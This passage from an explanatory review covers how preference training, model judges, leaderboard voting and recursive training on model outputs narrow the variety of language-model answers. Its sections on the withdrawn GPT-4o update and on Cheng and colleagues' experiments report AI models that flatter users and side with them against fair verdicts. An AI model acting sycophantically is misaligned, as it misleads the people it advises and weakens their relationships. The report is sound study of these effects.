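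These estimates can't be put directly into the formula for the trained model, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole response and the estimates use the average per token. With β at 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would wrongly give an exponent of 6.7 and raise A's share to 99 percent. If A, B and C are each 100 tokens long, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is only 0.0057 for whole responses. The exponent is then 1.06, and A's share rises from 60 to 61 percent. With β at 0.01, the exponent is 1.57 and A's share is 72 percent. The estimates are good evidence that the lean exists, but the sharpening they imply ranges from negligible to substantial, depending on β and answer length.

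The analysis also controlled for only one aspect of quality, correctness. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may well be more predictable. Length is another possible confounder. The opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, so short texts tend to have a lower average probability per token. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored as extremely unpredictable, and they had to put the writing prompt before each story when scoring it. Zhang and colleagues' formula also takes the prompt into account, which reduces the problem, but if raters prefer longer answers, some of that preference could still be mistaken for a preference for typical text.

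A second test covered four more preference datasets and five other base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The lowest figure is within the margin of error of 50 percent. This test is weaker than the first because it didn't control for correctness, and correct answers are often more probable than wrong ones. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains only GPT-4's choices, not human ones.

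No published study appears to have re-estimated α or disputed it directly. Later papers tend to restate the finding. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites it to explain why models keep reusing the same names.

### Is typicality bias what makes models less varied?

Raters' taste for the familiar may not be the main cause of the loss of variety, because Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that much of the loss occurs before raters' choices enter training. The researchers asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score roughly halved at each later stage, to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8 percent after preference training with DPO, the first stage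 to use raters' choices.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which a model loses output variety depends on its training data. They followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained in the same three stages but on different data, and compared them across 15 tasks. The Think version, which imitated worked reasoning from only two teacher models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent in DPO. The Instruct version, which imitated more varied sources, lost 38 percent in fine-tuning and 23 percent in DPO. Both ended with similar amounts of the original variety, 34 percent for Think and 38 percent for Instruct. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average.

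Other evidence suggests that models lose variety during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Typicality bias may explain part of that reduction, but so may the exaggeration of majority preferences, which happens even when raters don't favor familiar text. Separating the two effects would require training a model on preference data with the typicality bias removed, and none of these studies did that.

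### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call *verbalized sampling*. For example, the user asks a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a model that always gives its most probable response can still produce variety if that response contains several answers. When asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical one, but when asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it may give a list that reflects how common different jokes were in the training text. They prove that such a response could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. The proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities, so it doesn't show that models do this in practice.

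In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When the researchers asked for one state at a time, a few states such as California and Texas dominated. Asking for probabilities thus returns popular answers to roughly their original share, but it doesn't favour better ones.

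The table compares three ways of asking for the same number of texts. The automatic score rises as texts differ more in meaning, and the human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time, automatic score | Plain list | List with probabilities | One at a time, human rating | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
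| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic score, asking for a plain list produced 59 to 89 percent of the gain in variety, so most of the benefit came from asking for several texts at once. Human ratings showed the same for jokes, but raters found a plain list of stories hardly more varied than stories written one at a time. For stories and poems, most of the difference they noticed came from asking for probabilities.

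The evidence on quality is thinner, because the people in this study rated only variety and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the writing. It graded poems from the basic method about the same as poems from the alternatives. Across the writing tests, quality fell somewhat in smaller models and less in larger ones. A version of the method in which the model reasons before writing raised quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

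Small models may not be able to follow such a request. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write a story to which it would give a probability below 10 percent. The stories were no less predictable than its ordinary ones. The researchers think it used melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be predictable to a language model. They asked for one story at a time, so they tested only part of Zhang and colleagues' method.

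The probabilities that models state are better used to get varied answers than as measurements. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for travel destinations with probabilities and got 34 or 35 different places from single requests, whereas repeatedly asking for one destination gave almost the same answer each time. The study treats the stated figures as the model's beliefs about what travellers choose. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which the confidence levels that models gave to a list of candidate answers often added up to more than 100 percent.

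### Do language models prefer text they find probable?

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, both to compare finished models and to label preference data. The model's biases then enter training just as human raters' do.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with users' votes on the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

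Familiarity explains a model's bias toward its own answers better than authorship does. Of the six open models the researchers tested first, four favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more strongly than people did, and so did all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so they could not check the explanation on that model.

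Comparing the judge with human voters matters because a model that prefers its own answers may write better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for ignoring this possibility. But human votes only record what users liked. If users also favour familiar text, Wataoka and colleagues measured how much more the models favour it, not the full size of the bias.

If training makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge, each generation of judges could reward a narrower style than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at every stage of their training. The writing did become more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories had 7 to 9 percent lower surprisal per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to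 25 percent lower for Zephyr.

The estimated increase in the judges' preference for the more predictable of two stories was below one percentage point at every stage, and at most about five points on the pairs that differed most. This is evidence against the feedback loop, at least in small models and on the ten story prompts the researchers used. It doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, because a judge can have the bias from the start without training making it stronger.

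Training did damage the judges in another way. The researchers asked each judge to compare stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. Every judge reliably chose the real story when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, the untrained models still reliably chose the real story, but none of the trained ones did. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr chose the shuffled copy 87 percent of the time. Such a judge would reward unusual text whether or not it made sense, which is the opposite of typicality bias but no better for quality.

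The more predictable story may also be the better one. When Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of Zephyr's stories without knowing which was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that changes from a neon display to a metal ball between sentences. Eight pairs and two readers are too few to be conclusive, but a judge who also preferred the predictable stories might be recognising coherence.

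Some other biases are easier to establish because researchers can edit an answer without improving it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most model judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that padding an answer with repetition could make some of them prefer it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests a longer list of biases the same way, including a preference for precise figures and technical terms.

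### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A *sycophantic* model flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

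The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but also called the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

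OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval can't show that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response.

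OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April. By 27 April it had changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it started restoring the previous version. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

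### How people rate advice that agrees with them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts in an experiment with a control group, which the GPT-4o episode lacked. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had blamed the poster, the models said the poster was not at fault 51 percent of the time on average.

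The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum's verdict. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, participants rated the agreeable model's answers about 9 percent higher for quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But it made them more convinced that they were right, by 62 percent in the imagined disputes and 25 percent in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 and 10 percent respectively. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the number of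 participants to 2,405.

Even a 9 percent difference in ratings could have a large effect after training. No one in the experiments was asked to choose between the two kinds of answer, but if the difference meant that 55 percent of people would pick the agreeable one, ideal preference training with β at 0.1 would raise that answer's share from 50 to 88 percent.

The forum's verdict is a popular vote, so it is an imperfect standard for good advice, but it is independent of the person asking, unlike that person's own rating. Sycophancy differs from a drift towards popular answers because a sycophantic model agrees with each user. It would tell a user who favours the bus that the bus is the quickest route to the hospital, and tell one who favours the tram that the tram is. Its answers across all users could be as varied as their opinions, so a study that measured only variety would not detect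 the problem.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Crowd-voted leaderboards also rank models by approval, with users comparing answers from two unnamed models and picking the one they prefer. Developers advertise their rankings, which gives them a reason to train for votes. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, reported that answer length and formatting such as headings and lists affected votes. They began publishing a ranking that statistically adjusts for these features, and later made it the default.

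*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, notes that when users write open-ended prompts, it is hard to separate a liking for an answer's style from a real preference. Users may also think less of an answer because it arrived slowly. Adjusting for length would not correct for either influence.

Developers can also gain by choosing which version to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the true value. If the versions differ in style, publishing only the best result selects the one voters like most.

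The operators disputed parts of the analysis. They said any developer could submit models for testing, and it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. That answers the charge of favouritism, but any company that tests many versions still benefits from picking the highest-scoring one. Llama 4 was an example of tuning for votes. The version Meta entered in April 2025 was experimental and optimised for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

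### What preference training improves

These findings don't show that raters mostly reward the wrong things. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the responses people chose with those they rejected. The chosen ones were slightly longer and more positive in tone, but length, sentiment and politeness each explained little of people's choices. In Zhang and colleagues' data, raters preferred the less typical response in about four out of ten pairs.

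The best-known evidence that training on human preferences improves answers comes from InstructGPT, an early example of the method from OpenAI in 2022. On tasks that required it to use only the text provided, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it was built from. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was also trained on example answers written by people, so these gains can't all be attributed to preference training.

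Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's finished Think model, given one attempt per problem, correctly answered 93 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model. But accuracy had already reached 92 percent after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In creative writing, both finished versions of Olmo 3 lost about 63 percent of the base model's variety, yet a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A model judge may be biased toward familiar stories, but a margin that wide probably reflects a real improvement as well.

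Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only, to see how much of the lost variety was mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so the models had mostly lost good alternatives. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 percent remained, because most of the lost variety was wrong code.

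## What happens over many generations of training on model outputs?

A slight bias matters more if the trained model's outputs become training data for its successor. This can happen by accident, when developers collect web text that earlier models wrote, or by design, when they use a model to generate training data. Researchers call the damage that can build up *model collapse*, although they disagree about how severe it has to be to count.

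Chance loss, sharpening and selection can each change how common each answer is in every generation, but only sharpening favours an answer because it is popular.

### Rare answers lost by chance

Random sampling can eliminate an answer by chance, but it doesn't lower the answer's expected share. An answer with a 1 percent share is missing from a set of 100 samples 37 percent of the time, and sets with more than one copy offset this. Common answers are safer only because they are less likely to be missing from a set.

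Biologists call this *genetic drift*. In their standard description, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the one before. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction to the subject, explains that every copy present at the start has the same chance of eventually taking over. If 60 of 100 samples are A, 30 are B and 10 are C, then C has a 10 percent chance of becoming the only answer. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same holds for a model that exactly reproduces the shares in its training sample.

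With quality scores of 6, 7 and 9, the expected quality at the end is therefore 6.6, the same as at the start. Pure drift destroys variety without lowering average quality across many chains of models. But someone who depends on one chain has a 60 percent chance of ending up with the worst answer.

Drift is slow when samples are large. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) measures it by S, the expected chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same. After m rounds with n samples each,

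S after m rounds = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S at the start)

For shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, S starts at 0.46. After a hundred rounds, it reaches 0.80 with 100 samples per round but only 0.465 with 10,000. Keeping some of the old text also helps. In Riis's model, replacing only half of the text in each round, with the same batch size, cuts the variance of each random change to a quarter.

Stopping drift altogether while training only on the previous model's output requires ever larger samples. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training as a random walk whose steps get shorter as samples get larger. They prove that, if the training method is unbiased, sample sizes must grow faster than linearly. The variance added in each round is inversely proportional to the sample size. With sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on, the total added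 variance grows without limit, but with sizes of 100, 400, 900 and so on, it never exceeds 1.65 times the amount added in the first round.

Real networks also add errors. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared trained networks with the Wright–Fisher prediction and found a measurable bias. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than predicted. But some of the variety they preserved consisted of spurious items.

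### Sharpening and the experiments that started the debate

Sharpening is much faster than drift, and larger samples don't slow it. Squaring the shares of A, B and C twice, as in the distillation example, reduces C from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Milder sharpening also accumulates. If each answer is a single token and every model in a chain writes at a temperature of 0.9, the shares of A, B and C after ten rounds are 87.5, 12 and 0.5 percent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) likewise warns that low temperatures remove rare text from the next training set.

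The best-known experiment on model collapse involved both sharpening and chance. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model predict the block after each one. They trained the next model on these predictions and repeated the process for several generations.

When training used no original text after the first round, the models' predictions of real articles got worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity, from a starting value of 34. Keeping a random 10 percent of the original text in every round made the decline minor. Later models lost variety, writing more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also accumulated mistakes, writing some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation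 model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

The researchers generated the text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the rest. That is a form of sharpening, so the experiment can't show how much damage chance alone would have done. Le's filtering experiments on the same model suggest that chance alone would have done much less, since keeping the most probable half of the samples removed far more of the rare words than keeping a random half did.

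### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most early experiments, researchers threw away the old data in each round. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that this caused the collapse, and that models remain stable if developers add synthetic data to the data they already have.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested this claim in three settings that others had used as evidence of collapse. In one, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples. When each new model trained only on the previous model's output, predictions of real text kept getting worse. When each new model trained on the original examples plus everything earlier models had written, predictions stayed about as good. The other two settings, which used simple statistical models, gave the same result.

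Accumulating data limits drift because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. Suppose C's true share is 10 percent and every generation contributes 100 answers. If new answers replace the old ones, each round moves C's share by about 3 percentage points in a random direction, until C has either all of the answers or none. If new answers are added to the old ones, the second batch is half of the data and moves the share half as far, the third moves it a third as far, and so on. The variance then grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error in C's share therefore stays below 4 points, compared with 3 points after training on the real answers alone, even though real answers eventually make up almost none of the data.

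Kazdan and colleagues calculated how much of the original variance remains indefinitely for numbers drawn from a bell curve. If each round's new samples are added to the old ones, 84 percent remains with ten samples per round and 98 percent with a hundred. If new samples replace the old ones, none remains.

Training on all the accumulated data requires more computing power in each generation, so the researchers also tried training each model on a random sample of fixed size drawn from all of it. Predictions were worse than with full accumulation, but they deteriorated more slowly than with replacement and usually levelled off. This scheme is probably the closest of the three to what developers do.

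The researchers also found that adding a little synthetic data improved predictions when real data were scarce, but any amount made predictions worse when real data were plentiful.

### What counts as collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues asked a different question and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied models that predict numbers and showed that when even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, a larger dataset can stop improving the model. Suppose C's true share is 10 percent, but 1 percent of the training text comes from an old model that never gives C. As the dataset grows, the new model's estimate settles at 9.9 percent, and adding more of the same mixture won't raise it to 10.

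A developer who expects more data to keep improving a model might call this a collapse, though a user would not notice a tenth of a percentage point. The result is compatible with the stability that Kazdan and colleagues found, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Definitions of model collapse vary. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish *early* collapse, in which a model loses rare outputs, from *late* collapse, in which its outputs hardly resemble the original data and often vary much less. Other researchers use the term for error that grows without limit, or for slower improvement as data is added. Kazdan and colleagues reserve it for models that become useless. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions, some of which conflict. They argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting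 all earlier data.

Early collapse is the most relevant definition of collapse for rare, high-quality answers. Stable average performance doesn't rule it out, because rare answers contribute little to the average.

### How much fresh data a chain needs

Accumulation preserves what the first dataset contained but can't add to it. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked what happens if each generation also gets some new human text. They studied a simplified language model that learns the share of each possible next token by counting. R is the average squared error in those shares, α is the proportion of fresh human text and n is the number of samples in a round. They prove that

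R in round t = (n₀/n_t) × R₀ + ((n_t − 1)/n_t) × (1 − α)² × R in round t − 1

The first term is the new sampling error. The second is the error carried over from the previous model, which fresh text reduces. If α and n stay constant, the error settles at a fixed multiple of the first model's error. The table gives that multiple for 10,000 samples per round.

| Fresh human text in each round | Final squared error, as a multiple of the first model's |
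|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

A small amount of fresh text prevents most of the damage, but if the datasets stay the same size, no later model does better than the first. If the datasets grow without limit, the error falls to zero for any fixed proportion of fresh text. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the harm came from text written by an old model that never improved. Here the synthetic text comes from the latest model, so its errors shrink as the models improve.

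Even if the proportion of fresh text shrinks as 1/t, where t is the round number, the error still falls to zero when datasets grow in proportion to t². Guaranteeing an improvement in every round is harder. With 10 percent fresh text, each dataset has to be about 5.3 times as large as the last.

Fresh text can also bring back an answer that a model has lost. If 10 of 100 samples come from people, and a tenth of people give C, at least one new example of C appears in 65 percent of rounds. But fresh text only pulls C towards the share of people who give it, regardless of how good C is.

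Bakshi and Chakraborty also show that accumulating data without fresh text can't improve on the first model's estimates. Synthetic data did help when real data were scarce, probably because the synthetic samples filled gaps that the training method would otherwise have left, and so made better use of the same information. In the counting model, the method already uses all the information in the data, so synthetic samples can't help in this way.

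### Losses that average scores miss

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tracked both variety and performance while training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own text. The table gives the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples and its perplexity on real text (lower is better).

| Generation | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
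|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

After two generations without real text, entropy had fallen by a quarter but perplexity had improved. A developer who looked only at performance would have continued, and two generations later the model was worse than at the start. In all five runs with another small model, trained on simple stories, entropy fell before performance worsened, usually by two generations.

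With 10 percent real text, GPT-2's performance held up. Its entropy fell even faster at first and then partly recovered, so a fall in entropy doesn't always lead to collapse. Zhang also proposes a system that adjusts the amount of synthetic text when the warning signs appear, but in the story experiments, keeping it at a constant 27 percent did slightly better.

Counting the members of a rare category can be just as misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators for six rounds on mixtures of real pictures of clothing and slightly distorted synthetic ones. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The distortion had made other items loosely resemble bags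 and real bags less recognisable.

The researchers found they could forecast such losses without running the whole chain. They trained many models for one round, measured how each responded to different numbers of rare examples, and combined the results mathematically. When they changed the strength of the distortion, their forecasts of the risk were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that assumed models copy the shares in their data. The method failed for one of ten simpler generators, whose errors changed from round to round, and it has not been tested on language models.

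### When people choose the next generation's data

People often select model outputs before anyone trains on them. For example, an image generator may offer four pictures, of which the user enlarges and shares only one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what happens when each model trains on the outputs that people picked from the last one (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, 2024).

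They assume that a person sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to its appeal, which is exp(r) for an output with reward r. When K is very large, each round multiplies every output's share by its appeal, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose outputs A, B and C have appeals of 1, 2 and 4.

| Round | Shares of A, B, C (%) | Average appeal | Variance of appeal |
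|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 30, 10 | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 37.5, 37.5, 25 | 2.13 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 6.4, 25.5, 68.1 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.5, 8.5, 90.9 | 3.81 | 0.35 |
| 10 | under 0.1, 0.3, 99.7 | 3.99 | 0.01 |

In every round, average appeal rises by the variance of appeal divided by the current average. In the first round, the rise is 0.84/1.60 = 0.53. The rise depends on variance because people can favour better-liked outputs only if some are liked more than others. Once nearly all outputs have the highest appeal, the variance is close to zero and the average stops rising. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal also rises to the maximum, and the variance falls to zero, when people choose among only a few outputs. If they choose among K outputs, no answer's share can grow by more than a factor of K in one round, so a small K slows the change.

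If several answers tie for the highest appeal, they all survive the repeated training and keep their relative shares, at least with unlimited data. With finite samples, chance can still eliminate some of them.

In the table, a rare answer replaces a popular one because people like the rare one better. If people found A most appealing, the same process would eliminate B and C, whatever their quality. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with large K, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore correspond to β = 0.1, which turns a 60 percent preference into a 98 percent share. In a test, they selected small images by a classifier's confidence, and repeated selection amplified the classifier's biases.

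Including original data in each training set limits the effect. If half of each training set has the original shares and the other half consists of selected outputs, the shares of A, B and C in the example settle at 38.2, 26.3 and 35.5 percent. C is still far more common than it was originally, but A and B do not disappear.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the analysis to people who disagree by adding random variation in taste to each output's reward. Without original data, the loop still ends with whichever answers have the highest average appeal. Suppose 60 percent of users find short answers twice as appealing as long ones, and 40 percent find long answers twice as appealing as short ones. The average appeal is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 for short answers and 1.4 for long ones.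 The odds of a short answer rise by a factor of 1.6/1.4 in each round, so an even split becomes 98 percent short after thirty rounds.

But the model draws a new taste for every output, as if a different person scored each option. If one person with a settled taste compares all the options, the answers a minority prefers can survive. When long answers become scarce, the users who like them pick them whenever they can, and in this example the split settles at 80 percent short and 20 percent long. So the amount of variety that selection removes depends partly on whether disagreement reflects stable tastes or random variation.

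Without original data, the result is also fragile, because when two answers have nearly the same appeal, a tiny change in taste decides which one takes over. Zhao and colleagues prove that enough original data makes the outcome stable. Their proof requires more than half of the data to be original when people choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Smaller amounts may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

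### Filtering synthetic data

Developers can use a program to make the selection, such as a detector that tries to remove model-written text. Suppose half of a dataset is human text, and the detector keeps 90 percent of the human text and 30 percent of the model-written text. The filtered dataset is 75 percent human but 40 percent smaller.

Detectors of synthetic text become less useful as models improve. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that a detector's two error rates, the share of human text it rejects and the share of synthetic text it keeps, must add up to at least 1 minus the *total variation distance*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that people and the model produce a text from any given set. If it is 0.1, a detector that keeps 90 percent of human text must also keep at least 80 percent of synthetic text, so it would raise the human share of an evenly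 mixed dataset from 50 to at most 53 percent. It also ignores quality, so it can remove a correct synthetic proof and keep a human mistake.

A verifier selects for correctness instead. As in distillation, a perfect verifier removes wrong answers without changing how common the right ones are relative to each other. In later rounds it has no wrong answers left to remove, but the rarer right ones can still disappear by chance.

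Verifiers that make random mistakes can still work well over several rounds of training. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. A model that starts at 40 percent right reaches 86 percent after one round and 98 percent after two. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the verifier accepts a convincing wrong answer 95 percent of the time and the right one 90 percent of the time, the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one grow by about 6 percent each round, and after fifty rounds they are about fifteen times as high.

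Riis compares selection with unfiltered reuse in simple models that predict each word from the previous few. If these models publish everything they generate, the text eventually contains no patterns longer than those they use to predict the next word. If a filter selects for a quality that requires longer patterns, those patterns persist.

However, the filter has to select for the right quality. In an illustration with Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis selected text that the model could continue for several more words. The model kept more of its three-word patterns, but its writing became more repetitive. Riis also points out that keeping only finished proofs or working programs removes the failed attempts, which a later model might need in order to learn how to search for a solution.

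### Models that train on one another's outputs

The web contains text from many models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' outputs as well as its predecessors'. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained two copies of the same language model on different private data, science questions for one and school mathematics problems for the other, along with text from a shared collection of books. In each later generation, they trained each copy on a mixture of its original data and text that both copies had generated.

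The table gives results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters after 15 generations. Lower prediction loss is better. Similarity is an automatic measure of how close the two models' outputs are in meaning, and 1 means they have the same meaning.

| Measure | At the start | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
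| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on the books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half the training text was generated, each model gained much of the other's ability and got almost no worse at its own subject. Their outputs also became more alike. When all the training text was generated, the similarity of their outputs on the two subjects rose by about as much, but the mathematics model got considerably worse at mathematics.

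Greater similarity is therefore not always a loss. Two models should answer mathematics problems more similarly if both have learned school mathematics than if only one has. The rise in similarity on the shared books is more worrying, since neither model had anything new to learn about them from the other. But that similarity also rose when the models trained on no generated text, because both kept training on the same collection. The experiment doesn't distinguish better answers from merely common ones. The researchers also prompted the models with their private questions, which made it easy for knowledge to spread.

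### Iterated learning and the learner's own bias

Psychologists studied chains of this kind before language models existed. In *iterated learning*, one person learns from examples, then produces examples for the next person. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that the results of such a chain can reflect the learners more than the original examples.

Griffiths and Kalish assumed that each learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible rule before seeing any evidence. The learner updates these probabilities using the examples, picks a rule in proportion to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce new examples for the next learner. They proved that, under broad conditions, the probability that a learner picks a given rule converges to that rule's prior probability, whatever rule the chain started with.

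Suppose a language can put the verb first or last, and learners give these rules prior probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Each learner hears one sentence, which follows the speaker's rule 75 percent of the time, and then adopts each rule with the probability they now give it. A learner who hears a verb-first sentence gives the verb-first rule a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 92 percent. One who hears a verb-last sentence still gives it 57 percent. If the first speaker puts verbs last, the next learner adopts the verb-first rule 0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 57 = 66 percent of the time. The probability rises to about 78 percent for the learner after that, and then settles at the prior of 80 percent.

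The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable rule. In this example, they choose verb-first after either kind of sentence, so the chain adopts it permanently and an 80 percent bias becomes a 100 percent majority. Language models differ in the same way depending on whether they sample their answers or always give the most probable one.

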